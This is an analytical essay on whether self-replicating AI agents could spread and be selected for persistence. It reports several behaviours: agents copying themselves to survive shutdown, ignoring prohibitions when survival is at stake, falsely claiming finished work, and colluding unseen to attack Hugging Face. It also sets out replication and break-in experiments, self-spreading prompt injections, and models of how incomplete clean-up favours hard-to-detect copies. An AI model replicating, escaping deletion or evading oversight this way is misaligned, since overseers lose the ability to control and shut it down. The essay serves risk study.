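*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Fortune Cat written in the name of an agent on Conway's servers, claims that the agent had run for more than 230 hours (just under ten days) and had about $7.61 left. Even if this is accurate, the balance doesn't show how much the agent earned and how much someone gave it.

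Registration figures don't show how many agents are running. RNWY reports that more than 30,000 agents registered in the first week of ERC-8004, a registry standard on the Ethereum blockchain, but it also says that such registries are cluttered with inactive entries. RNWY has an interest in saying so because it offers a way to check whether agents are active.

*The Graveyard*, from build or die, lists 66 agents that stopped on a platform where agents run until their deposit is gone, though users shut some of them down before then. The list has the opposite bias from a snapshot of running agents. It leaves out every survivor, so it can't show what share of agents lasted.

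Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a second-hand account of a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each. Five ran out of money. The sixth was still running after five months, looking for paid programming tasks and writing books to sell. That would be a case of survival without copying, and we can't tell from one agent which traits helped. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that some agents seem to raise money, but it is very hard to separate fact from hype when people are selling guides to making money with OpenClaw.

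Traits could also spread between agents that aren't parent and child. EvoMap is a network where agents publish "assets" for other agents to reuse. In a study of 128,000 agents and 1.5 million assets, Ye (2026) found that 98% of the assets were never reused. The other 2% still comes to about 30,000 assets, but reuse alone doesn't show that an asset helped any agent keep running.

### Why Tierra is a poor guide to deployed agents

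Programs in Tierra had far more opportunities to evolve than any language-model agents on record. A billion instructions is enough for each of the roughly 375 programs in memory to copy itself more than 3,000 times, at about 800 instructions per copy, while Spore.fun had only five generations. Copying in Tierra also took only a little processor time and memory, whereas an agent in Spore.fun first had to attract enough buyers to push its token's value to $500,000.

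Ray kept Tierra's programs inside a simulated computer because programs that evolved in the code of real machines might become viruses that are hard to eradicate. He also doubted that real machine code would evolve much, since almost any random change breaks it. Agents defined by text files tolerate changes much better, and they can plan changes to themselves, which Tierra's programs could not do.

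Nobody was trying to stop any particular program in Tierra, but companies have many reasons to stop an agent, including its cost. Ofria did work against the organisms he was studying and eventually won, but he could track every lineage and delete any organism. A company with complete records of its own agents might be able to do the same, but this would be much harder with agents on other people's servers.

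## Can today's AI agents copy themselves, and have they done so?

In laboratory tests, several models can now copy themselves onto poorly defended servers when the prompt tells them to. There is much less evidence about what they do without such a prompt. As of mid-October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of an agent spreading copies of itself outside an experiment, except where people had set it up to reproduce, as in Spore.fun.

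### From separate skills to complete copies

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, an early set of replication tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. *RepliBench* divides replication into four skills: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, test these skills separately, mostly with simulated banks and cloud companies.

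Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts at a task in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in nine families. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because an agent that failed nine times to copy its weights out of a real company would probably attract attention. Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

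AISI's *RepliBench* web page says that a model probably can't replicate unless it can do all the tasks, and that even then it might fail to combine them. A low score can also understate ability. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished when they had done nothing.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. They did best at obtaining money and computers and worst at starting copies and keeping them running. Those last two skills matter most for selection, because starting copies raises the copy rate and keeping them running lowers the deletion rate.

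### The Fudan experiments and how much help they gave

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University tested the whole process at once. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they told two open-weight models to replicate themselves as running instances. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. Neither model refused. In one failed trial, the agent shut down its own model because it suspected that it was another program in its way.

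The group then extended the test to 32 models, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of them copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The smallest of the 11 had about 14 billion parameters (weights), few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as model size increased from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters.

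The agents had a good deal of help, since they could already reach the target machine, it had basic software installed, and their scaffold made them plan three steps ahead. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on the 2024 paper, calls the task "rather trivial" because the agent mostly copied files and ran them. It notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a stricter standard, which includes earning money to obtain more computing power. It still accepts that the experiments plausibly prove the narrower ability to copy themselves.

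This criticism is strongest against the idea that such agents could escape and survive on their own. It is weaker for agents running inside a company, where they may already have access to other machines that someone else pays for.

In one of the 2024 experiments, Pan and colleagues added a few lines of code to an agent's start-up files, as an attacker might, so that a shutdown signal would prompt the agent to copy itself. The original agent shut down but left a running copy with the same lines in its start-up files. The copy thus inherited a self-preserving disposition, although a person had written it. According to the commentary, the paper gives no success rate for this test.

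### Breaking in and copying: the Palisade study

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research did not give agents access to the target machine. They told the agents to break into it and install a working model there, together with its scaffold and prompt. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
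|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

It makes sense to leave out refusals when testing ability, but a copy that refuses to make more copies adds no more to a lineage than one that tries and fails. When refusals are counted as failures, the small Qwen3.6-27B does considerably better than GPT-5.4.

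The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install a different model. The new agent inherits the scaffold and the prompt but not Opus's skill, so later copying attempts succeed at Qwen's rate.

Copies could also make further copies. In the longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy received the original prompt and continued without human help. The researchers stopped the experiment after the third copy. Air and colleagues describe only one such run. If each step worked 33% of the time, as in the single-copy tests, about one attempt in 27 would complete all three.

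Conditions were much easier than on the open internet. Each target had one planted weakness and no layers of defence, and the prompt named the machine to attack. The target also needed a graphics processor large enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding exploitable machines of this kind would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using such agents than about agents acting alone (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Selection could operate in either case.

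### Where the figure of 13,000 copies comes from

Palisade also built a simulator in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit.

Simple compounding gives nearly the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, 81% of attempts succeed, and nobody removes any copies, the total grows by a factor of 1.81 each round. Over 16 rounds, that is 1.81^16, or about 13,000.

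This calculation assumes that every copy succeeds as often as Opus, which the experiment did not show. If a single Opus agent kept making copies that ran Qwen3.5-122B, and those copies succeeded 19% of the time, the same twelve hours would produce about 65 copies. Most of the difference between 65 and 13,000 therefore comes from assuming that copies are as capable as the original agent.

### Small models on household devices

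On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether small models could spread among cheap internet-connected devices. Gupta's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with under 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled with the full sequence. It also reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests with some security steps removed. volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) names only GLM-5.2 as completing it and says the devices were emulated.

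The same article reports that when a nine-billion-parameter model passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting itself up on a device rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. This result is more relevant to selection because later generations inherited what earlier ones had learned, and it helped them copy themselves. It is not yet evidence of selection, which would require lineages with better notes to displace those with worse ones.

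Copying was also slow. Preparing the smaller model to run took 28 to 51 hours, while each copy in Palisade's chain took under an hour. Anthropic estimates that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* points out that the experiments do not show that such replication is happening in the real world.

### Do agents copy themselves when nobody tells them to?

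All the success rates above come from agents that were instructed to replicate. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 agents without that instruction, counting some models twice because they ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers that can host many instances of a program, and had ten trials in each of two scenarios.

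In the first scenario, requests pile up and the agent has to bring its workload back to a healthy level. In the second, an automated process keeps removing instances of the agent's service, and the agent has to keep the service available. Neither prompt mentions copying. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the agent made any copies and how often it made more than the task needed (the overuse rate).

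| Model | Overuse when requests pile up | Overuse when instances disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Fourteen of the 21 agents made too many copies in at least half their trials in at least one of the two scenarios, but only one agent, a version of Qwen3-32B, did so in both. So the results don't support a single ranking of models by how readily they copy themselves. A type of agent that gained share during traffic surges could lose it when instances started to disappear.

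The missing instruction matters less than it seems to, because copying was the intended solution in both scenarios. The first task required an agent to have at least three instances running. The second required it to set up a new, separate group of instances that the removal process would not touch. Zhang and colleagues call this "escape" and say they do not endorse it as safe, but they also scored it as success. An agent that escaped was following an order to keep its service available, so its persistence was closer to instructed than to spontaneous.

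In a variation on the first scenario, the prompt forbade agents to use cluster resources, and o4-mini made copies in two trials instead of nine. When the prompt added that failure would lead to shutdown, the number rose to three. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that agents disregard limits when their survival is at stake, but one extra trial in ten could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models stopped copying completely when the prompt forbade it. Their table shows this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial.

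Other evidence on whether agents are inclined to copy themselves is mixed. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes further experiments by Pan in which models, with "a little bit of prompting", broke into remote computers and copied themselves to get more resources. But Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations, even as ability rose. AISI adds that a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model would try to replicate spontaneously.

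### Is adding instances to a service self-replication?

Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as deploying a complete copy on other machines or clusters without human supervision. Most of what they measured fits this definition poorly, because the agent had permission to use the cluster and an administrator could remove the extra instances. Ordinary cloud software also adds instances automatically when traffic rises, and this is not usually considered self-replication. The Claude and GPT agents copied only their own files and settings, so every copy still relied on the company that runs the model.

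The extra instances still raise the agent's copy rate. In the first scenario, Qwen2.5-72B added an average of 6.6 instances per trial and Claude Sonnet 4 added two. If both handled traffic surges on the same cluster and nobody removed the extra instances, Qwen agents would become a larger share of the agents running there, even with no disposition to resist shutdown. If the operator cut every service back to its normal size after each surge, the difference would disappear within hours.

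Setting up a separate group of instances has a more lasting effect, because the process that removes the original instances misses the new ones. This could lower the deletion rate as well as raise the copy rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate group in seven of ten trials, the most of any model.

### What spread in the Hugging Face incident?

The best-known real incident of possible spread happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. 444.hu's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026) says the agents worked together without the researchers' knowledge and attacked another company, then OpenAI's own system.

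METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them, nearly 60%, joined the attack. None of these figures counts copies that agents made of themselves.

Agents may have persuaded one another through the board, much as Ash passed its "constitution" to Jarvis, or they may have reached the same idea separately. Neither explanation requires any agent to have copied itself. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know what each agent had read before it joined.

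The message count also doesn't show whether any agent stored the plan in its memory or passed it on to new agents. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, so survival doesn't appear to have been their motive.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The week between the end of the attack and this finding would have mattered a great deal if the agents had been copying themselves, because it was long enough for many generations at the speed of Palisade's chain.

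*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that an OpenAI testing system found messages that caused agents to paste the same message into their own emails and files. This happened in simulations, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them. The agents copied the messages but not themselves, so the number of agents stayed the same.

### Which conditions for selection do these findings meet?

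The agents in these studies came closest to meeting the condition on inheritance. Palisade's agents passed on their weights, scaffold and prompt, and the Fudan agent passed on its response to shutdown. There is hardly any evidence for the conditions that involve deletion, because researchers ended the trials themselves.

| Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents running side by side have lasting differences | Models differ in how often they refuse to copy and how many copies they make, but the rates change with the task |
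| The differences affect survival or copying in use | Shown for copying, in tests only |
| The advantage remains once deletion is counted | Not measured |
| New agents inherit the disposition | Shown for weights, start-up code and prompts |
| The advantage lasts long enough to matter | Not measured |
| Copying outpaces deletion and machines are available | Only in a simulator with unlimited targets |

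Palisade's experiment had most of what a test of selection would need. Air and colleagues used 22 versions of the prompt and found that rewording it could get around refusals. Since copies can receive their parent's prompt, agents whose prompt leads to fewer refusals could leave more descendants. But the researchers restarted agents for most steps and never let agents with different prompts compete for the same machines.

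On an isolated network, researchers could start equal numbers of agents on each of two of these wordings, let each agent pass its wording to its copies, and delete agents at random to keep the total constant. If the same wording took over in run after run, that would show selection for faster copying. To test self-preservation, they would also need a clean-up process that some agents could avoid, and a comparison group in which avoiding it did not affect which agents they deleted.

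## When does deletion outpace copying?

Deletion outpaces copying when a copy produces, on average, fewer than one new copy before it is deleted. The reproduction number R, which is the copy rate divided by the deletion rate, is then below 1.

Suppose a company's agents occasionally start unauthorised copies of themselves. Each copy makes 0.1 further copies a day, and people delete each one at a rate of 0.2 a day, so a copy lasts five days on average. In that time it makes an average of half a copy, so R is 0.5.

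That half copy leaves a quarter of a copy on average, then an eighth, and so on. Counting the founder, the whole lineage comes to

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) = 2 copies.

Two thirds of founders leave no copies at all, and every lineage eventually dies out.

### Steady escapes

A lineage that always dies out can still be a lasting problem if new ones keep starting. If the company runs 1,000,000 authorised agents and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of producing an unauthorised copy, about 100 new lineages start every day. The number of unauthorised copies, n, settles where additions match deletions:

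100 + 0.1n = 0.2n, so n = 1,000.

On a typical day, 100 copies escape, the existing ones make another 100, and people delete 200. The unauthorised copies stay at about 0.1% of all running agents, and their number isn't growing. This is the m/c balance again, with m at 1 in 10,000 a day and c at 0.1 a day.

Some diseases that people catch from animals behave this way. People have kept catching the MERS coronavirus from camels since 2012, even though each patient outside hospitals infects fewer than one other person on average. Reducing contact with camels lowers case numbers without changing how well the virus spreads between people. Likewise, halving the escapes would cut the 1,000 copies to 500 but leave R at 0.5.

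The number of copies is much more sensitive to the deletion rate when R is close to 1.

| Deletion rate per day | R | Average lineage | Unauthorised copies at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 333 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 | 3 | 2,000 |
| 0.11 | 0.91 | 11 | 10,000 |
| 0.10 | 1 | No finite average | Rises by 100 a day |
| 0.09 | 1.11 | No finite average | Eventually doubles every 69 days |

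A company could find 10,000 unauthorised copies even if R is only 0.91, so a large number doesn't necessarily mean that they are multiplying out of control. Records of where each copy came from would help the company estimate R. In a steady state, the fraction of new unauthorised copies that come directly from authorised agents is 1 − R. If half do, R is 0.5, and if almost none do, R is close to 1.

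Steady escapes also give copies repeated chances to change. Suppose one new copy in 10,000 acquires a lasting change that raises its R to 2. With 200 new copies a day, this happens about every 50 days. Half of these lineages die out by chance, so one that survives would start about every 100 days.

### Taking over agents that already exist

In these examples, each copy adds to the number of running agents. An agent or program can also spread by taking over an existing host, such as a computer or another agent. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with the SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible) model, in which an infected host can recover and then be infected again.

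Let i be the share of hosts that are infected. The transmission rate β is the number of new infections per day that one infected host causes while all the others are clean, and the deletion rate γ is the rate at which someone clears an infected host. The share then changes at a rate of

βi(1 − i) − γi.

The factor 1 − i is there because contact with an already infected host achieves nothing. While i is very small, the infection grows if β exceeds γ, which is the same threshold as R = 1. Above the threshold, growth stops when β(1 − i) = γ, or

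i = 1 − γ/β.

This is the *endemic level*. If β is 0.25 a day and γ is 0.1 a day, R starts at 2.5 and the infection settles at 60% of hosts. Only 40% of contacts then reach a clean host, so each infection leads to 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 new one.

Faster clean-up achieves little when R is very high. Doubling γ from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the endemic level only from 96% to 92%. But doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the level from 60% to 20%, and above 0.25 the infection dies out. A single large clean-up changes i but neither of the rates, so unless it removes every case, the infection climbs back to the endemic level, which is 60% when γ is 0.1.

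### What computer viruses did

According to the National Academies' *Microbial Threats to Health* (2003), models of this kind go back to Ronald Ross's work on malaria and to Kermack and McKendrick. In *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks* (2012), Xu, Lu and Xu credit Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White with first adapting these models to computer viruses, in work published in 1991 and 1993.

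White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, summarise that work at IBM and describe two simulations of 100 computers. When the transmission rate was five times the deletion rate, the virus spread and then levelled off, as the model predicts (the formula gives 80 infected computers). When the transmission rate was 10% below the deletion rate, the virus caused only a few infections before dying out.

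IBM also recorded virus incidents among several hundred thousand real PCs for six years, and fewer than 10% of the known viruses ever appeared. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. The ones that spread took months or years to become common. People mostly exchanged disks and software with the same few others, so a virus soon ran out of clean computers nearby, and its growth could be closer to linear than exponential.

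Some viruses became rare when computers changed. The Stoned virus could infect a computer only from a disk in its first drive, and it began on 5.25-inch disks. As more PCs came with 3.5-inch first drives, it could infect fewer computers, so its transmission rate fell. The Jerusalem virus instead had a rising deletion rate. Windows often failed to start on a computer where this type of virus was active, so users had the machine repaired whether or not they knew the cause. Jerusalem was one of the most common viruses in 1990, but IBM recorded only five incidents in 1994.

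White and colleagues sold anti-virus software but didn't credit it with these declines, because even older programs could detect all the common viruses, and some of those viruses were still spreading. For AI agents too, a change in server prices or in how providers check payment could affect R more than a campaign against any particular type of agent.

The Michelangelo virus scare of March 1992 also provided a natural experiment with a single large clean-up. News stories predicted that the virus would destroy the data on hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers. Many people checked their machines, and the total number of virus reports reached a record. Reports then fell below their earlier level for a few months before rising again.

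Worms can spread much faster. *Parallels Between Biological and Computer Epidemics* (Chen, 2004) defines a worm as a stand-alone program that uses security holes to copy itself to other computers, whereas a virus modifies an existing program or file. The Morris worm reached hundreds of computers in less than a day in 1988, according to *System Dynamic Model for Computer Virus Prevalence* (Abdelaz and Wahba, 2002). In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. People could not respond fast enough to affect R.

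By 1995, White and colleagues had noticed that the few network outbreaks usually ended within hours or days and did not return, because people removed the program and strengthened their defences. The SIS model fits these outbreaks less well. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (2006), Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie instead model cured computers as immune. They find that a small outbreak stays small if the cure rate divided by the infection rate per connection exceeds a measure of how well connected the network is, which is five if every computer has five neighbours.

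### Delay, uneven spread and exposed relatives

A constant deletion rate implies that someone might find a copy in its first minute. If nobody can detect a copy until it is five days old, and the deletion rate is 0.2 a day from then on, its average life rises from five days to ten. If each copy makes 0.1 copies a day, R rises from 0.5 to 1. To keep R below 1, defenders must delete the average copy in less time than it takes to make another. In Palisade's longest chain, each copy took just under an hour to make.

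A delay before anyone starts looking for copies matters less. If each copy makes 0.1 new copies a day and nobody notices for 30 days, one copy becomes about 20 on average. But if people then start deleting each copy at a rate of 0.2 a day, it makes an average of only 0.5 new copies before it is deleted (R = 0.5), so the lineage still dies out.

Two lineages with the same R can also have very different chances of lasting. Epidemiologists use a *dispersion* number, k, to describe how unevenly cases spread infection. When k is small, most cases infect nobody and a few infect many. If copy and deletion rates are constant, k is 1, and half of all lineages with an R of 2 die out. If k is 0.1 instead, 89% die out, but the survivors grow larger because the average size across all lineages is the same.

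An infection can spread more easily when some computers have many more contacts than others. Suppose one computer in ten has 20 contacts and the others have two. The average is 3.8 contacts, but a computer reached through a randomly chosen connection has 11.5 on average, because well-connected computers are on more connections. The same bias filled the auditor's list with long-lasting agents. R can therefore be much higher than an estimate based on the average number of contacts. APS Physics' *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly* reports a 2001 finding that servers reaching many computers at once make viruses almost impossible to eliminate.

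Defenders gain most when finding one copy leads them to others. Suppose each copy makes 0.3 new copies a day, and people find and delete each copy at a rate of 0.2 a day. R, the ratio of the copying rate to the deletion rate, is then 1.5. If the records from each discovery lead to one more copy on average, the deletion rate doubles to 0.4 and R falls to 0.75.

If every discovery exposes the whole lineage, perhaps because all the copies pay from the same account, no lineage can last indefinitely, even if R would otherwise be far above 1. Each new copy gives someone another chance to discover them all. At the same rates, a lineage has an average of 1 + 0.3/0.2 = 2.5 running copies when its first discovery ends it. The 1993 IBM paper described a related idea, the "kill signal", in which people check neighbouring machines after finding an infected one, and suggested that this could explain why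 so few machines in well-protected companies were infected.

### Epidemic models of language-model agents

Three studies from 2026 apply these ideas to language-model agents, but they cover instructions or behaviour spreading between existing agents, not agents starting new copies of themselves.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, separate how often unsafe behaviour begins from how well it spreads. When all agents are alike, their model reduces to

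R = contact rate × chance of adoption / recovery rate.

Recovery includes both an agent correcting itself and someone isolating or resetting it. As with escapes, making agents less likely to go wrong on their own reduces the number of outbreaks but does not change how far each one spreads.

The model also allows for different types of agent, which matters if a company tests each type separately. Suppose there are two types, and each affected agent influences on average 0.5 others of its own type and 0.8 of the other type. Unsafe behaviour would die out in a fleet of either type alone, but in a mixed fleet R is 1.3, so it could spread.

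Wu and colleagues measured something close to the chance of adoption. They tested four set-ups on 20 scenarios. Agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases where they resumed work that already included an unsafe plan. If the chance of adoption in real use were 40%, R would be 1 when an affected agent reached 2.5 others on average before recovering. At 95%, it would have to reach just over one.

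Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R from a test of a single step. They did not measure contact or recovery rates, and they observed no outbreak. They also ran too few normal tasks to detect rare failures reliably. By their calculation, seeing no failures in 20 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%, so a company could learn nothing from a test this small about escapes that happen 1 time in 10,000.

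In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the SIS model to project how infection would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. The chance of infection per contact comes from their laboratory tests and ranges from 40% to 84%, depending on the language model. They assume that each infected agent contacts five others per "interaction cycle", which has no fixed length in hours or days.

If operators clear 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infection settles at 95% to 97% of all agents. If they clear half, it settles at 37% to 58%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more frequent clean-up cannot by itself prevent an infection on this scale.

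The paper's own model does not support that conclusion. The infection dies out in the projection with one contact per cycle and half of infected agents cleared. Even with five contacts, the formula implies that the infection would die out if operators cleared more than 67% of infected agents per cycle for the most resistant AI model, or 81% for the least resistant. Whether anyone could clear that many depends on whether a cycle lasts an hour or a month.

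The charts also label values of 2.0 to 4.2 as the reproduction number, but these count new infections per cycle, not per infection. Zhang and colleagues state in the text that the ratio that determines the threshold is between 21 and 32 after allowing for 5% clearance. They add that people may notice suspicious requests in real channels and that some operators use safer settings, both of which would lower this ratio.

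*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures R in simulated outbreaks. In three simulated settings, 30 people each had an AI assistant that read and wrote shared documents. A harmful instruction could pass from one assistant's memory into a document and from there to another assistant. The researchers ran each setting once with each of four models and counted how many others each infected assistant infected.

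| Model | R for assistants infected by step 15 | R for those infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | Over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| All models | 1.66 | – | 0.79 |

Spread was uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, and the top 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Each model had only 19 to 30 early infections, so one assistant could shift the result considerably. A single Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early R would be about 1.4.

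The later values of R are below 1 because fewer clean assistants were left to infect, and because assistants infected later had less time to infect others before the run ended. The simulation didn't include any clean-up, so the early values show that an instruction can spread when nobody removes it, but not how much clean-up would stop it.

Resetting the infected assistants might not be enough. The documents would also have to be deleted, because they could reinfect assistants after a reset. In one run, a single document kept infecting readers for 41 steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. In another, one lineage stalled for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants. Someone who reset every infected assistant during that pause might have thought the outbreak was over.

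### Taking over agents is not the same as making new ones

When an instruction takes over existing agents, the total number of agents stays the same. If it levels off at 60% of a fleet of 40,000, 24,000 agents are affected and 16,000 are not. If agents instead start 24,000 new copies, all 40,000 original agents may still be running, and someone has to pay for the extra machines.

Unlike a new copy, an agent that has been taken over keeps its own model, tools and most of its memory, so a self-preserving disposition can spread by takeover only if a message or file can carry it. Clearing such an agent, unlike deleting a copy, returns a usable agent to its owner, but that agent can be taken over again.

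So none of the three studies measured R for agents that copy themselves. Palisade's simulator comes closer, since it produced 13,000 copies, but it didn't include deletion, so it can't show when deletion would outpace copying.

### Agents that choose targets and defenders that learn

In the basic SIS model, infected hosts contact others at random. The model therefore overestimated the growth of early computer viruses, which spread mostly within small groups of people. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, because assistants came across infected documents only occasionally. Both cases suggest that the early exponential growth in the *AgentWorm* projection may be too fast for agents that communicate mainly within small groups.

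A model that assumes random contact could also underestimate how fast agents spread if they choose their targets. Suppose an attempt to break into a machine succeeds 50% of the time on the easiest 10% of machines and 1% of the time on the rest. An agent that tries machines at random succeeds 5.9% of the time. One that can recognise the easy machines succeeds 50% of the time at first, but only 1% of the time once they are all taken. An estimate of R from the first few days would then be far too high for the later period.

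Choosing targets can also raise the endemic level. In the earlier SIS example, infection leveled off at 60% because most contacts reached hosts that were already infected. If agents could avoid those hosts, infection would keep growing until almost no clean hosts were left. The threshold would not change, because few contacts reach infected hosts while infection is rare.

Defenders can lower R during an outbreak as they learn. If they work out how to recognise one copy, they can search every machine for the same sign, and a security update can protect many machines at once. Chen and Carley (2001), in *The Impact of Countermeasure Spreading on the Prevalence of Computer Viruses*, study how to distribute updates and warnings more efficiently by comparing four strategies in simulations. Whether defenders get ahead depends on how fast the update reaches machines compared with how fast the copies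 do. A detection rule based on the first copies may also miss later ones that have changed.

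## Does incomplete deletion leave agents that are harder to delete?

A clean-up that misses some agents tends to leave the ones that are hardest to find. If the survivors make copies that are just as hard to find, the next clean-up will work less well.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warns that AI systems may soon be able to evolve. It argues that any attempt to control such systems that is less than 100% efficient "will select for the capability to circumvent the control" (quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*). The paper compares this to the way widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance. Szathmáry's institute adds the example of pests that resist pesticides, and concludes that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete" (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). Boudry disagrees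 about how dangerous the result would be, but he accepts that trying to eradicate self-copying AI systems would favour those that evade control.

### Three sweeps

Suppose 1,000,000 unauthorised agents are running, and 100 of them are hard to detect. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary agents but only 50% of the hard-to-detect ones. The last column shows what happens if the survivors triple after each sweep.

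| Sweeps | Ordinary | Hard to detect | Hard-to-detect share | Total | Total with tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% | 10,049 | 30,147 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 20% | 125 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5 | 93% | about 14 | 364 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 6.3 | 99.8% | about 6 | 507 |

Hard-to-detect agents are 50 times as likely to survive a sweep as easy-to-detect ones (50% against 1%), so each sweep multiplies the ratio of hard-to-detect to easy-to-detect agents by 50. Without copying, this is only the survivorship effect, and the number of hard-to-detect agents still falls, from 100 to 12 or 13 after three sweeps.

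As with the strict and lax companies earlier, deleting fewer ordinary agents would lower the share of agents that are hard to detect, but not their number. If the fleet is short of machines, however, it would also lower their number, because deleting ordinary agents frees room for hard-to-detect ones to copy themselves.

### What happens between sweeps

If the population doesn't grow back between sweeps, more sweeps will eventually delete every agent. After ten sweeps, there is a 91% chance that no agent is left, and after 14 the chance is 99%. If all million agents had been ordinary, four sweeps would have been enough for a 99% chance.

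If the 14 survivors of the third sweep instead grow back to a million, and every copy is faithful, 93% of the new population is hard to detect. The next sweep then deletes 54% of the agents, compared with 99% in the first, so incomplete deletion can make later sweeps less effective.

A type maintains its numbers if growth between sweeps replaces what each sweep deletes, which is the R = 1 threshold again. Ordinary agents must multiply 100-fold between sweeps to do this, but hard-to-detect agents only need to double. If both types triple, the total falls to 364 and then rises by about half from one sweep to the next. It passes a million again after 23 sweeps.

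The company would be slow to notice, because it can count the agents it deletes but not the ones it misses. With tripling, the number deleted falls from about 990,000 in the first sweep to 30,000, 1,000 and 195 in the next three, and doesn't rise until the fifth, when it reaches 254.

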